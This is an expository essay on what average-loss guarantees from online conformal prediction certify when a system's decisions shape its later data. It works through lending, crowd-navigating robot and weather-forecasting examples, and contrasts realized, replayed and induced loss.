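# What long-run loss bounds mean when decisions shape future data

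## Average-loss guarantees and the ways decisions change later data

A long-run loss bound is a mathematical guarantee for a system that makes decisions one after another and learns the result of each. It guarantees that the average loss stays at or below a chosen target, apart from an excess that shrinks toward zero as decisions accumulate. Most of the theory dates from 2021 or later and belongs to online conformal prediction. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies a bound of this kind to a simulated robot crossing a crowd of pedestrians, to automated stock trading and to the speed of a factory conveyor belt. The bounds appeal to engineers because they require no assumption about where the data come from. They are also hard to interpret, because in many applications the system's decisions affect the data it later receives.

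### A lender with one dial

Suppose a lender uses a statistical model to predict each loan applicant's probability of default, and approves everyone whose predicted risk is at or below a threshold λ. At λ = 0.05 the lender approves only the safest applicants, and at λ = 0.20 it also approves many riskier ones. The threshold is the control parameter, the single number that an online method adjusts after each round, and a larger value means riskier decisions. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same lender as an example, except that larger values of its parameter mean stricter lending.

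A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that scores one decision after its outcome is known. Here the loss is 1 if the lender approves an applicant who then defaults, and 0 if the applicant repays or the lender rejects the application. The target ε is the highest average loss the lender will tolerate, so ε = 0.05 allows five defaults per hundred applications. This average includes rejected applicants, so the default rate among approved loans can be higher than ε. If the lender approves 40 of the hundred, five defaults are an eighth of its loans.

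This scoring method also doesn't penalize caution. The simulated lender in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) earns interest when a borrower repays, loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, and gets zero for a denial. Its score doesn't include the interest it might have earned from good customers it turned away.

How should λ move? In the method of Lekeufack and colleagues, the lender adds to λ a small multiple of the difference between the target and the latest loss. Take a multiple of 0.01 and a target of 0.05. A default then lowers λ by 0.0095, and any other result raises it by 0.0005, so nineteen rounds without a default cancel one round with a default. The threshold ends up back where it started exactly when one application in twenty has ended in default. If defaults come faster than that, λ keeps sinking, and once it falls below zero no applicant qualifies and the losses stop. (The example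 assumes that the lender learns at once whether a loan went bad. Real loans take months or years.)

### A probability and an average

The method grew out of work on prediction sets. Instead of a single best guess, a model can give a set of outcomes it treats as plausible. For example, it might predict that a borrower will repay between 80 and 100 percent of a loan. The set covers the outcome if the outcome falls inside it, and coverage is how often this happens. If a miss is a loss of 1 and a hit is a loss of 0, then 90 percent coverage is an average loss of 0.1.

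Ordinary conformal prediction builds such sets around any model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), opens with a version in which the analyst fits the model on half of the past data and then measures, on the other half, how far each prediction fell from the truth. Sorting those errors gives a safety margin. With 99 held-out borrowers and a tolerated miss rate of 10 percent, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The next borrower's error is equally likely to take any of the hundred places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the margin with probability at least 90 percent. A poor model produces intervals too wide to be helpful, but they still meet this guarantee.

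The step about equally likely places assumes exchangeability. A sequence of data points is exchangeable if every ordering of the same points is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed population have this property, and so do names drawn from a hat without replacement. For the lender, it means that shuffling the files of the 99 past borrowers and the next one would not change the sequence's probability. A recession breaks the assumption, and so does a change in the lender's own approval rule, because the people who borrow under the new rule differ from those who borrowed under the old one.

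In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) dropped the assumption of exchangeability and accepted a different kind of guarantee. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, makes the next prediction set a little wider after a miss and a little narrower after a hit. The share of misses then approaches the target on any sequence, random or not. With a 10 percent target and the step size they used in their experiments, 0.005, their bound implies that the number of misses never differs from a tenth of the rounds by more than 181, however long the run. This bound is loose after 1,000 rounds, when it allows the miss rate to be 18 percentage points from the target, but after 100,000 rounds the gap is below a fifth of a point.

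They tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version with no adjustment missed far too often for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version's miss rate stayed near its target. Lekeufack and colleagues later extended the method from prediction sets to decisions with any bounded loss, so it also applies to the lender's decisions.

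The older guarantee concerns the probability of a miss on the next case if the data are exchangeable, while the newer one concerns the average miss rate over the rounds so far and holds for any data. That average can be right even when the probabilities behind it are badly wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that this happens even when the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If the step size stays fixed, the chance of covering the next outcome swings forever, coming arbitrarily close to 0 and then to 1. The method alternates between sets that contain almost nothing and sets that contain almost everything, yet the average coverage is still 90 percent.

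Shrinking the steps over time reduces the swings, but some conflict between the two goals is unavoidable, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) showed in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. A forecaster with exactly a 10 percent chance of missing in every round would, over a million rounds, typically miss about 300 more or fewer than 100,000 times by luck alone. A method that must keep the count within 181 of 100,000 has to compensate for luck, which it can do only by making some rounds' sets too wide and others too narrow. Gui and colleagues proved that a method can match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, if the permitted gap between average and target shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds. They also proved that any tighter limit reduces accuracy in individual rounds.

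The difference matters when someone uses a prediction set to choose an action. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) do this in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*. They found that long-run coverage does not determine how likely the outcome is to fall outside the set in a given round, so they had to add a separate correction to estimate that probability. Similarly, the lender cannot infer from an average loss of 5 percent over ten thousand applications that the current applicant has a 5 percent risk of default.

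### Four routes from decisions to later data

A guarantee that holds for any sequence also covers sequences that the lender has influenced. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the feedback by the part of the process that a decision alters. For average-loss guarantees, it is more useful to divide feedback slightly differently, into four routes by which decisions change later data.

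**Decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.** A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main example, since a court cannot observe whether a defendant it keeps in jail would have returned for trial. The paper also cites findings that testing credit models on approved applicants misstates the models' accuracy for all applicants.

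More data of the same kind does not help. Mansouri (2026) gives a small example in *Hidden Tails* that can easily be adapted to lending. In the lending version, outcomes are recorded for a quarter of a population, and half of those people repaid while half defaulted. One model predicts that everybody repays and another that everybody defaults, so each is wrong for half of the recorded people. If all the unrecorded people would have repaid, the first model is wrong for an eighth of the population and the second for seven eighths. If they would all have defaulted, the figures are reversed. The records are identical in both cases, however many are collected.

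None of this affects the lender's running average loss, because a rejected applicant counts as a loss of 0 by definition, so the lender always knows its loss. It does harm the risk model, which keeps learning only from approved applicants. Prediction sets have a similar problem when a system chooses among several actions. In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that coverage can be right on average over recorded outcomes but wrong for actions the system seldom takes.

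**Decisions move the system into a new state.** Here the outcome is recorded, but the next round starts from a different state. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) simulates this with 500,000 applicants whose scores lie between 300 and 850. Scores change by a different fixed amount after a rejection, a repayment or a default, so the approval thresholds determine the distribution of scores after deployment. In *Simulating Eutopia*, a borrower who invests a loan and repays it becomes richer, while one who defaults is no better off than before. Pagan and colleagues distinguish changes in score from changes in wealth. The distinction matters because a change in score affects what the lender can see, while a change in wealth affects whether the borrower can pay.

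**Decisions determine which inputs are tested next.** Suppose the lender mails offers to households that its model rates as promising, or makes small trial loans to the kind of customer the model is least certain about. The model then affects who applies. A rejected applicant still appears in the data, with a file and a loss of 0, but a household that never gets the letter does not appear at all. The purest cases come from outside lending. Wang and colleagues point to work that uses online conformal methods to calibrate the model in Bayesian optimization, a search technique that fits a model to the experiments done so far and uses it to pick the next one.

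The pool can also shift without anyone choosing it, as when people from a group with low approval rates stop applying. Pagan and colleagues simulated a version of this on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one less interested in the promoted item than the other. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The less interested group fell from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there.

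**Decisions make people change their behaviour.** The standard example comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021). When a bank judges an applicant risky, it charges a high interest rate, and the heavier payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* describes such cases by replacing the single fixed distribution of ordinary statistics with a function from each deployed model to the data that result from using it.

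Applicants can also respond to the rule deliberately. If they learn what the model rewards, some will open extra credit lines to look safer without becoming better able to repay. Li and colleagues add a slower mechanism, in which a bank's loan policies affect what people buy, and the bank later uses those purchases to estimate risk.

One decision can change later data in several of these ways at once. Rejecting an applicant hides an outcome and may lower or raise the applicant's score. The applicant's friends may also decide not to apply, or learn from the rejection how to game the form.

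Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a survey of 84 works, distinguish changes in data that come from outside a deployed model from changes that its own deployment causes. An average-loss guarantee applies equally to both. Suppose two lenders in different towns start with the same threshold λ and have the same losses in the same rounds over a year. In the first town, a factory closes and its workers fall behind on their payments. In the second, the lender's own interest rates are the only thing that causes borrowers to default. The adjustment uses only the losses, so λ follows the same path in both towns and the same bound holds. Yet the second lender could have had fewer defaults by charging less, and its ledger cannot show how many fewer. Because the bound holds however the losses arise, it remains an open question what it certifies about the decisions of a lender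 that helped cause them.

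## What the bound proves and why a reacting world does not break it

The proof of the bound is short and mostly addition. Only one of its assumptions concerns the world outside the system, so the effects of earlier decisions can invalidate the proof only by making that assumption false.

### From the update rule to the bound

Let λ(t) be the control parameter in round t, ℓ(t) the loss in that round, and η the step size, which was 0.01 for the lender. The update rule of Lekeufack and colleagues is

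λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t))

Write this out for every round from 1 to T and add up the lines. Each value of λ between the first and the last appears once on either side and cancels, which leaves

λ(T+1) = λ(1) + η(εT − total loss)

Dividing by ηT and rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (λ(1) − λ(T+1)) / (ηT)

This equation is exact, so anyone can calculate the lender's losses from its threshold alone. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.10 and is 0.05 after 1,000 applications. The average loss is 0.05 + 0.05/10 = 0.055, so 55 applications ended in default.

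The average loss can therefore stay above the target in the long run only if λ keeps falling, roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) derives the same equation for a large family of online methods and proves that the average settles on its target if and only if the magnitude of the adjusted parameter grows more slowly than the number of rounds. An upper bound on the loss requires only that λ not keep falling at that rate. The bound still holds if λ rises forever, because the average loss is then at or below the target.

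Lekeufack and colleagues rule out λ falling forever by assuming a safe fallback. They assume that there is a setting λ_safe and a number of rounds K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε, whatever the data. Their formal definition covers only the first K rounds of the run, but their proof uses the property for any K rounds in a row, so an engineer has to check the stronger version.

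The fallback puts a floor under λ at λ_safe − Kη. To see why, suppose that λ did fall below this floor, and take the first round in which it happened. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so λ drops by at most η per round. Counting back, λ must have been below λ_safe in each of the K rounds before. The fallback then keeps the average loss over those rounds at or below ε, which means that λ did not fall on balance during them. But in that case λ was already below the floor K rounds earlier, which contradicts the choice of the first such round. (The argument also needs a starting value no more than one step below λ_safe.) Putting the floor into the equation gives the bound:

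average loss ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K) / T

With η = 0.1 and a starting value 1 above λ_safe, the safe setting is ten steps away. Over 1,000 rounds, if the fallback works in a single round, the slack is (10 + 1)/1000 = 0.011, and with a target of 0.05 the average loss cannot exceed 0.061. If the fallback needs 200 rounds, the slack is 0.21 and the ceiling is 0.26. It would then take about 19,100 rounds to bring the slack down to 0.011. A larger step size reduces the number of steps to the safe setting, but not the 200 rounds the fallback needs.

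K can be 200 even for a machine that stops in ten rounds. Suppose it has a loss of 1 in each of those rounds and none afterwards. Its average loss, counted from the first of those rounds, takes 200 rounds to fall to the target of 0.05. With a target of 0.01, K would be 1,000. The general bound allows an excess of 210 losses, which is far too pessimistic for this machine. We can get a tighter bound by using how the fallback works and not only how long it takes. A direct count shows that λ can fall at most eleven steps below λ_safe before the losses stop, so the excess is at most 21 losses.

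Prediction sets have the easiest fallback, since a set that contains every possible outcome cannot miss. Earlier proofs for prediction sets relied on this and required K = 1. Gui and colleagues state the bound on total excess misses as (B + η)/η, where B is the largest possible error score. This equals B/η + 1, which is the formula above with K = 1 and the longest possible distance to the safe setting. Prediction sets also have a lower bound on their average miss rate, because the empty set always misses and this stops λ from rising forever. Approving every applicant does not make anyone default, so the lender gets only the upper bound.

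### An adversary that can see the threshold

The argument uses the update rule, the range of the losses and the fallback. It assumes nothing about the source of the data, so the same bound held for the lenders in both towns. Theorists call a hostile environment an oblivious adversary if it fixes all its data in advance, and an adaptive adversary if it chooses each round's data after seeing the system's earlier decisions. In both cases, the equation holds for the sequence of losses recorded in the ledger.

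In *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, Principato and Stoltz (2025) treat adaptive conformal inference as a repeated game against an opponent who picks the outcomes and may be malicious. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) explicitly assumes an adaptive opponent in a harder problem, where the learner gets only partial feedback.

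The bound holds even against an adversary that sees λ before choosing the outcome. Suppose a fraud ring can read the lender's threshold before each application. Whenever λ is above zero, the ring sends an applicant whose predicted risk is just below λ and who will default. (Assume the model never predicts a risk of exactly zero, so a threshold of 0 approves nobody.) Starting from λ = 0.10, the ring gets eleven loans in a row, which pushes λ down to −0.0045. The lender then rejects the next ten applicants, which raises λ to just above zero, and the ring gets another loan. From then on, it gets one loan in every twenty applications.

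After 1,000 applications, the lender has made 60 loans, all to the ring, and the ring has defaulted on every one. The bound allows 61 defaults. The lender's average loss is still only 6 percent, because the average is taken over all 1,000 applications.

Seeing λ gave the ring no advantage over planning ahead. The update is deterministic, so anyone who knows the model, the step size and the starting value can compute each later λ from the applications before it. The ring could have written the same 1,000 applications before the first day. An adaptive adversary therefore cannot raise this method's realized average loss any more than an oblivious one that knows how the method works. The distinction matters for regret, which compares the realized loss with the loss of some other rule.

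### Why a weather forecaster can lose the same game

An older forecasting problem has the opposite answer. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid considered whether any method could guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather, and thought it doubtful but not impossible.

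*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) gives a counterexample to guaranteed calibration, in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. The formula for the chance of rain adds 50 percentage points to any forecast up to 50 percent and subtracts any higher forecast from 100 percent. Days with a forecast of 30 percent then have an 80 percent chance of rain, and days with a forecast of 70 percent have a 30 percent chance.

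Dawid gave a different proof in the same year. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, present the idea as a single rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is 50 percent or less. Rain then always follows a low forecast and never a high one, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

This trick fails against the lender because the lender can set λ below zero, where it incurs no loss whether an applicant would have defaulted or repaid. A prediction set containing both "rain" and "dry" likewise incurs no loss under either outcome. The weather forecaster has no such option, because no single probability is close to the truth both when it always rains and when it never does.

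Another difference is that a loss bound concerns one average over all rounds, while calibration requires the average outcome to match the forecast separately for each forecast value. Matching only the overall averages is easier, and Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani proved that a forecaster can do this without randomizing. If it moves its next forecast by a fraction of the latest error after each outcome, its average forecast approaches the average outcome on any bounded sequence.

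On Gupta and Ramdas's weather, a fraction of 0.2 soon makes the forecasts alternate between about 44 and 56 percent. It rains after every 44 percent forecast and stays dry after every 56 percent forecast. The average forecast of 50 percent matches the share of days with rain, but both individual forecasts are badly miscalibrated.

Forecasters can regain calibration by choosing their forecasts at random. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give the example of announcing 70 percent with probability one third and 50 percent with probability two thirds. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that randomized forecasts can be calibrated on any sequence. According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), randomly rounding a deterministic forecast up or down is enough, so the random element can be tiny.

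But the outcome must be settled before the random draw is revealed. If the announced number leaks first, the old rule defeats the forecaster again, just as playing rock-paper-scissors at random doesn't help against someone who can see your hand. This matters when people react to predictions, because a borrower may well learn the risk score before deciding whether to repay.

Two changes to the calibration test let a forecaster pass even when its forecasts leak. Foster and Hart pool days with similar forecasts before comparing them with the weather. They proved that a deterministic forecaster can pass this smoother test even if everyone knows the forecast in advance. Gupta and Ramdas let the forecaster announce two nearby probabilities and score whichever is closer to the outcome. With ten possible forecasts and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the calibration error beyond the tolerance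 is then at most 1 point after 1,000 days, without any randomness. The lender already had a move that was acceptable whatever happened, and the second probability gives the forecaster one too.

### A state in which every action costs 1

The lender's fallback works because rejecting an application has a loss of 0, however badly earlier decisions turned out. Many systems have no fallback that stays safe after earlier mistakes. For example, a delivery robot can drive around a muddy field or across it. Going around is slow but succeeds as long as the robot isn't stuck, with a loss of 0. Crossing is quicker, and a larger λ makes the robot more likely to try it, but the robot eventually gets stuck. Every delivery after that fails, with a loss of 1 whatever the robot does.

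Suppose the target is 0.05, the step size is 0.1, and the robot makes 100 successful deliveries before it gets stuck. λ rises by a total of 0.5 over the successful rounds, then falls by 0.095 in every round after that. After 1,000 rounds, λ is 85 below its starting value. The equation gives an average loss of 0.05 + 85/100 = 0.90, which matches the 900 failed deliveries out of 1,000. After 10,000 rounds the average is 0.99, and it tends to 1.

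The arithmetic still holds, but the premise fails because no choice of λ_safe and K keeps the average loss at 0.05 over K rounds in the mud. λ can therefore fall without limit. The rule keeps lowering it to make the robot more cautious, even though more caution no longer helps.

Feedback matters to the proof here because the fallback has to work in every state that the system's earlier decisions can lead to, including decisions made while λ was high. The proof therefore needs the fallback to work in any K rounds, not only the first K. Testing it from the starting position is not enough, because a robot that is cautious from its first delivery never gets stuck and would pass such a test for any K.

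In control engineering, the backward reachable tube of a failure is the set of states from which the system will eventually fail under any policy. From any state outside the tube, an ideal safe policy can avoid the failure forever. In practice, engineers often have to learn an approximation of the tube from data, and the approximation has errors.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use an online method to cope with these errors. Their system predicts how safe the next action is and switches to a learned backup policy if the prediction, minus a margin, is too low. The margin grows after the system overestimates safety. If this happens too often, the margin becomes infinite, which forces a switch to the backup.

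An infinite margin also means that the next prediction cannot count as an error, so the fallback works in one round. However, the loss counts overoptimistic predictions, not crashes. Huriot and colleagues do not certify that the backup policy is safe, and they describe their guarantee as soft. Their choice of loss makes the premise true by construction, but the bound does not establish whether the vehicle can still be saved.

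### Robots that react to one another

Robots moving among people or other robots are a good test case, because each may respond to the others. These reactions break exchangeability, and with it the ordinary guarantee for prediction sets. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that when a robot becomes more careful, the agents around it change their behaviour too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because new data lead to a new policy, which in turn changes the data. Both papers alternate between updating the policy and updating the prediction sets. The average-loss bound does not need these updates, but someone still has to supply the fallback.

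Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe setting may not exist for decisions and that finding one takes knowledge of the field. In their robot experiment, even standing still in a crowd was not always safe. When a rival method based on prediction sets left the robot with no path that counted as safe, the robot stopped, and pedestrians sometimes ran into it.

These pedestrians came from video recordings of a university campus, with a virtual robot added afterwards. They were an oblivious adversary because they could not see the robot or step around it. Real people usually would step around it, so a world that reacts can make a fallback easier or harder to find.

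In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) aimed to make the premise hold by design. Their robot predicts where the others will go and accepts only movements that satisfy a collision-avoidance constraint based on those predictions. λ loosens or tightens this constraint. The loss measures how much looser the constraint was than it would have been had the robot known the others' true movements. They proved that a low enough λ immediately brings this loss below any chosen level, so K = 1.

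The proof allows the other robots to react in any way, provided two conditions hold. First, errors in the predicted positions and velocities must have an upper bound. Huriot and Sibai consider this reasonable for agents with limited speed in a closed space. The caution required grows in proportion to the largest possible errors. Second, there must always be a movement that satisfies the tightened constraints.

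In one of their two test scenes, the second condition failed whenever the step size was above 1, because at some moments no movement satisfied every constraint. They suggest loosening λ at those moments until some movement does, but warn that this may affect the guarantee.

Even when the premise holds, the bound applies only to the loss the designer wrote down. In the other scene, the average loss landed close to its target in every run. With a target of 0, the average was 0.008, and the robot was in collision during 4 video frames. With a looser target of 0.2, the average was 0.2008, and it had no collisions. Lekeufack and colleagues found something similar when they set their robot to keep an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. With the smallest step size they tried, the robot kept an average distance of 3.3 metres and still hit someone.

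## Realized loss, replayed loss and the loss another rule would have caused

A long-run loss bound concerns the decisions a system actually took. Anyone deciding whether to keep the system, or how boldly to run it, also wants to know how a different rule would have done. There are two ways to calculate this, and they can give different answers when decisions change later data.

### Three averages

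Write a(t) for the action the system took in round t, and b(t) for the action some other rule would have taken. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the loss in each round depend on every action so far, which allows the environment to respond to past actions in any way. If L(t; …) is that loss, the three averages over all rounds are

realized loss = average of L(t; a(1), …, a(t−1), a(t))

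replayed loss = average of L(t; a(1), …, a(t−1), b(t))

induced loss = average of L(t; b(1), …, b(t−1), b(t))

Replayed loss is the loss from taking the other rule's action in each round while keeping the history that the system produced. Induced loss uses the other rule's actions and the history they would have produced. Against an oblivious adversary, earlier actions don't affect L, so the two are equal.

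The lender can read its realized loss from its ledger. It can also replay a stricter threshold by crossing out the loans that would not have met it and counting the remaining defaults. It can't replay a looser threshold, because it never learned whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The ledger doesn't show either threshold's induced loss, because a different threshold might have changed who applied and who could afford to repay.

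Engineers often use replayed loss to choose a setting before they deploy a system. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version of their method that replays every value of λ on n earlier cases and picks the boldest one whose average loss is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. With 99 past applications and a target of 0.05, the lender would choose the highest threshold that gives at most four defaults. The expected loss on the next case is then at most ε if a bolder setting never lowers the loss and the old and new cases are exchangeable. The cases are not exchangeable if the new threshold changes who applies. The online method needs no replay, because its update uses only the loss that occurred.

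### Two actions and two states

A small example shows how far apart the three averages can be. A system is in a good state or a bad one, and in each round it acts boldly or cautiously. In the good state, a bold action has a loss of 0.1 and a cautious action a loss of 0. In the bad state, a bold action has a loss of 0.5 and a cautious action a loss of 0.2. A bold action always puts the system in the bad state for the next round, and a cautious action always puts it in the good state. A lender might face something similar if a period of easy credit leaves its customers with more debt than they can manage.

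Suppose the system starts in the good state and alternates between the two actions, beginning with the bold one. It is then always bold in the good state and cautious in the bad state, so its losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Its realized loss is 0.15.

Replaying the rule "always bold" on the recorded states, which alternate between good and bad, gives losses of 0.1 and 0.5 in turn, with an average of 0.30. But a system that was actually bold in every round would be in the bad state from the second round on, and its average loss would approach 0.50. Replaying "always cautious" on the same states gives losses of 0 and 0.2 in turn, with an average of 0.10. A system that was actually cautious in every round would never leave the good state and would have no losses.

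| Rule | Realized | Replayed | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating (the rule in use) | 0.15 | | |
| Always bold | | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Always cautious | | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A long-run loss bound with a target of 0.15 constrains only the realized loss, not the loss another rule would have caused, which is the last number in the table. In this example, more caution would have eliminated the losses. But a reader who hears that a system reliably keeps its average loss at 0.15 will tend to infer that roughly this much loss is unavoidable and that more caution would not have helped much.

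The proof of the bound does rely on an assumption about caution, because it requires a safe fallback. Here, two cautious rounds in a row have an average loss of at most 0.10 from either state, so constant caution is a safe fallback with K = 2. An engineer who relies on the bound must therefore supply the premise that the induced loss of constant caution is at most ε in the long run. This premise doesn't determine whether that loss is 0.14 or zero.

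The alternating system does not adjust to its losses, but a system using the update rule from the previous section does. With a target of 0.15 and a starting value of λ = 0, a system that is bold whenever λ is above zero and cautious otherwise settles after one round into a 16-round cycle. In each cycle it is bold six times and spends six rounds in the bad state. Its losses over the cycle total 2.4, so its realized loss is again 0.15. The induced losses of the two constant rules are still 0.50 and 0.00, since they are unaffected by what this system did. The replayed losses are computed from this system's data, and they fall to 0.25 for "always bold" and 0.075 for "always cautious". The same alternative rule can therefore have different replayed losses under two systems with the same average loss in the same world.

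### A robot among recorded pedestrians

Lekeufack and colleagues ran their robot experiment on one drone video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, with the same starting point and destination in every run. At each step, a model predicts where the people nearby will walk, and the robot picks a path that balances getting closer to its destination against keeping away from the predicted positions. The control parameter λ sets this balance, and a larger λ gives less weight to avoiding people (the original experiment uses the opposite sign). The loss is minus the distance to the nearest actual pedestrian, so λ falls when anyone is closer than the 2-metre target and rises when everyone is farther away.

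They compared this controller with three alternatives. One gave no weight to avoiding people, and another gave it a large fixed weight. The third used adaptive conformal inference to build prediction sets for the pedestrians' future positions and steered around those sets.

| Planner | Time to destination | Collision | Closest approach | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on people | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
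| Prediction sets, three step sizes | 24.7 to 27.2 s | yes, in all three runs | 0.08 to 0.80 m | 4.6 to 5.2 m |
| Controller, step size 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Controller, step sizes 100, 500 and 1,000 | 16.2 to 17.4 s | no | 1.12 to 1.27 m | 3.6 to 4.0 m |
| Large fixed weight on people | never arrived | no | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

With a large enough step size, the controller was the only planner that reached the destination without hitting anyone. This is good evidence that adjusting decisions directly can work better than adjusting prediction sets, though it comes from one video with one run per setting. The result is weak evidence about the guarantee, because all nine runs met the 2-metre target, including five with a collision. Even the planner that ignored people kept an average distance of 4.1 metres, since most of the scene was empty most of the time.

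The recorded pedestrians could not react, so every planner faced the same crowd and the comparison is fair. Each planner ran from the beginning, and the robot's position depended on its earlier moves, so the distances in the table are induced losses for a world in which people never change course in response to the robot. A strict replay would have put the reckless planner at the controller's position at every step and scored only its next move.

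Such a test can show how well a planner copes with wrong predictions, but not how it would affect a crowd that notices it. Real people might have stepped out of the reckless robot's way, or stopped in confusion. The recording may also exaggerate how often people walk into a robot that has stopped. People's reactions could also affect the controller. If they leap aside whenever the robot comes near, the distances stay large, λ rises, and the robot moves more aggressively. Its average loss would look excellent because the pedestrians were avoiding the robot.

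The other two simulations in the same work also leave out such effects. In the factory simulation, the robot arm's failure rate is proportional to the speed of the conveyor belt. It fails on 20 percent of grasps at full speed, so a quarter of full speed gives the target failure rate of 5 percent. Since failures depend only on the current speed, replayed and induced loss are the same on average. In the trading simulation, the agent's purchases do not move the share price, although real markets do react to trades. The talk abstract *Online Learning in Reactive Environments*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, lists markets, healthcare and social networks as settings where it makes little sense to evaluate a rival strategy on the learner's own data.

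### The case for judging by outcomes alone

One response is to ignore hypothetical data and judge a system only by what happened. Philip Dawid developed this idea for forecasting and, in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), called it the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential". His later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, describes the underlying view of data as "just one darned thing after another".

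Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, list the premises separately. A forecast can take almost any form, including an action, so the argument covers a lender's approvals as well as a forecaster's percentages.

The system must also commit to each forecast before anyone sees the outcome. Otherwise the outcome could influence the forecast, and the score would overstate the forecast's accuracy. The online update meets this condition because it sets λ for each round using only losses from earlier rounds.

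Another premise is that only the forecasts' performance matters, not whether the theory behind them is true. Long-run loss bounds likewise concern only how well the lender's risk model performs.

The most controversial premise limits the evidence to the forecasts and outcomes that actually occurred. It excludes how the system would have behaved on other data and imaginary repetitions of the same experiment. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) shows what goes wrong without this premise. The paper's case is abstract, but two weather forecasters can illustrate it. Ann and Bob both give a 50 percent chance of rain for Monday. It rains, and both then give 80 percent for Tuesday. If Monday had been dry, Ann would still have said 80 percent, but Bob would have said 20. So as of Sunday, Ann's probability of rain on Tuesday was 80 percent and Bob's was 50. A test based on Sunday's probabilities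 could pass one of them and fail the other, although they issued identical forecasts for identical weather. A human forecaster also may not follow a fixed rule, in which case there may be no answer to what they would have said after a dry Monday.

Dawid concludes from these premises that the assessment of a forecasting system "should depend only on the forecasts it in fact delivered for that sequence". Dawid and Vovk call this the weak prequential principle. Realized average loss satisfies the principle because the lender can calculate that loss from the ledger without knowing how the threshold would have moved under other circumstances.

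The principle does allow comparisons between rivals. Dawid and Vovk suggest rejecting a forecaster if another decision maker with the same information can choose actions whose total loss falls below the forecaster's by an amount that grows without limit. Both face the same sequence of outcomes, so the rival's loss is a replayed loss. This is fine for real weather, because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

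In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid called the principle "rather vague" and said that hardly anyone apart from his two interviewers had taken it very seriously. He also said that the theory works well only for forecasts one step ahead. If a forecaster predicts a week ahead every day, the results start to depend on assumptions about the process behind the data. A change of lending policy raises a similar difficulty, since it may affect who applies for credit years later.

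### What a choice between rules requires

People evaluate systems to choose between them. Someone who adopts a new rule will get its induced loss, and replayed loss can be misleading about how large that will be.

Replay ranked the rules correctly in the two-state example, but it ranks them wrongly if the losses for a cautious action rise to 0.15 in the good state and 0.55 in the bad state, with everything else unchanged. A bold action now has a loss 0.05 lower than a cautious one in either state, but it still leads to the bad state. A system that is always cautious stays in the good state and has a realized loss of 0.15 per round. On its record, "always bold" has a replayed loss of 0.10. Under Dawid and Vovk's criterion, the cautious system should be rejected, because its total loss exceeds the rival's by another 0.05 every round. If the engineers then switch to the bold rule, their average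 loss climbs towards 0.50. More data would not have revealed the problem, because the bold rule's replayed loss is 0.05 per round lower than the cautious rule's on every possible record.

Arora and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. The replayed loss assumes that the environment responds to the actions the system took even though the system takes different ones. They point out that this is not feasible and that it is unclear why anyone should use it as a baseline. They propose comparing the system's loss with the induced loss of its best rival, and they call the difference policy regret.

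A defender of the prequential principle can reply that nobody observes induced loss. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, gives the example of a headache. I can time how long it lasts with aspirin or without it, but I can't do both for the same headache, so I can't measure the difference between the two times. Dawid warns that two theories can make the same predictions about everything observable but give different values for this difference.

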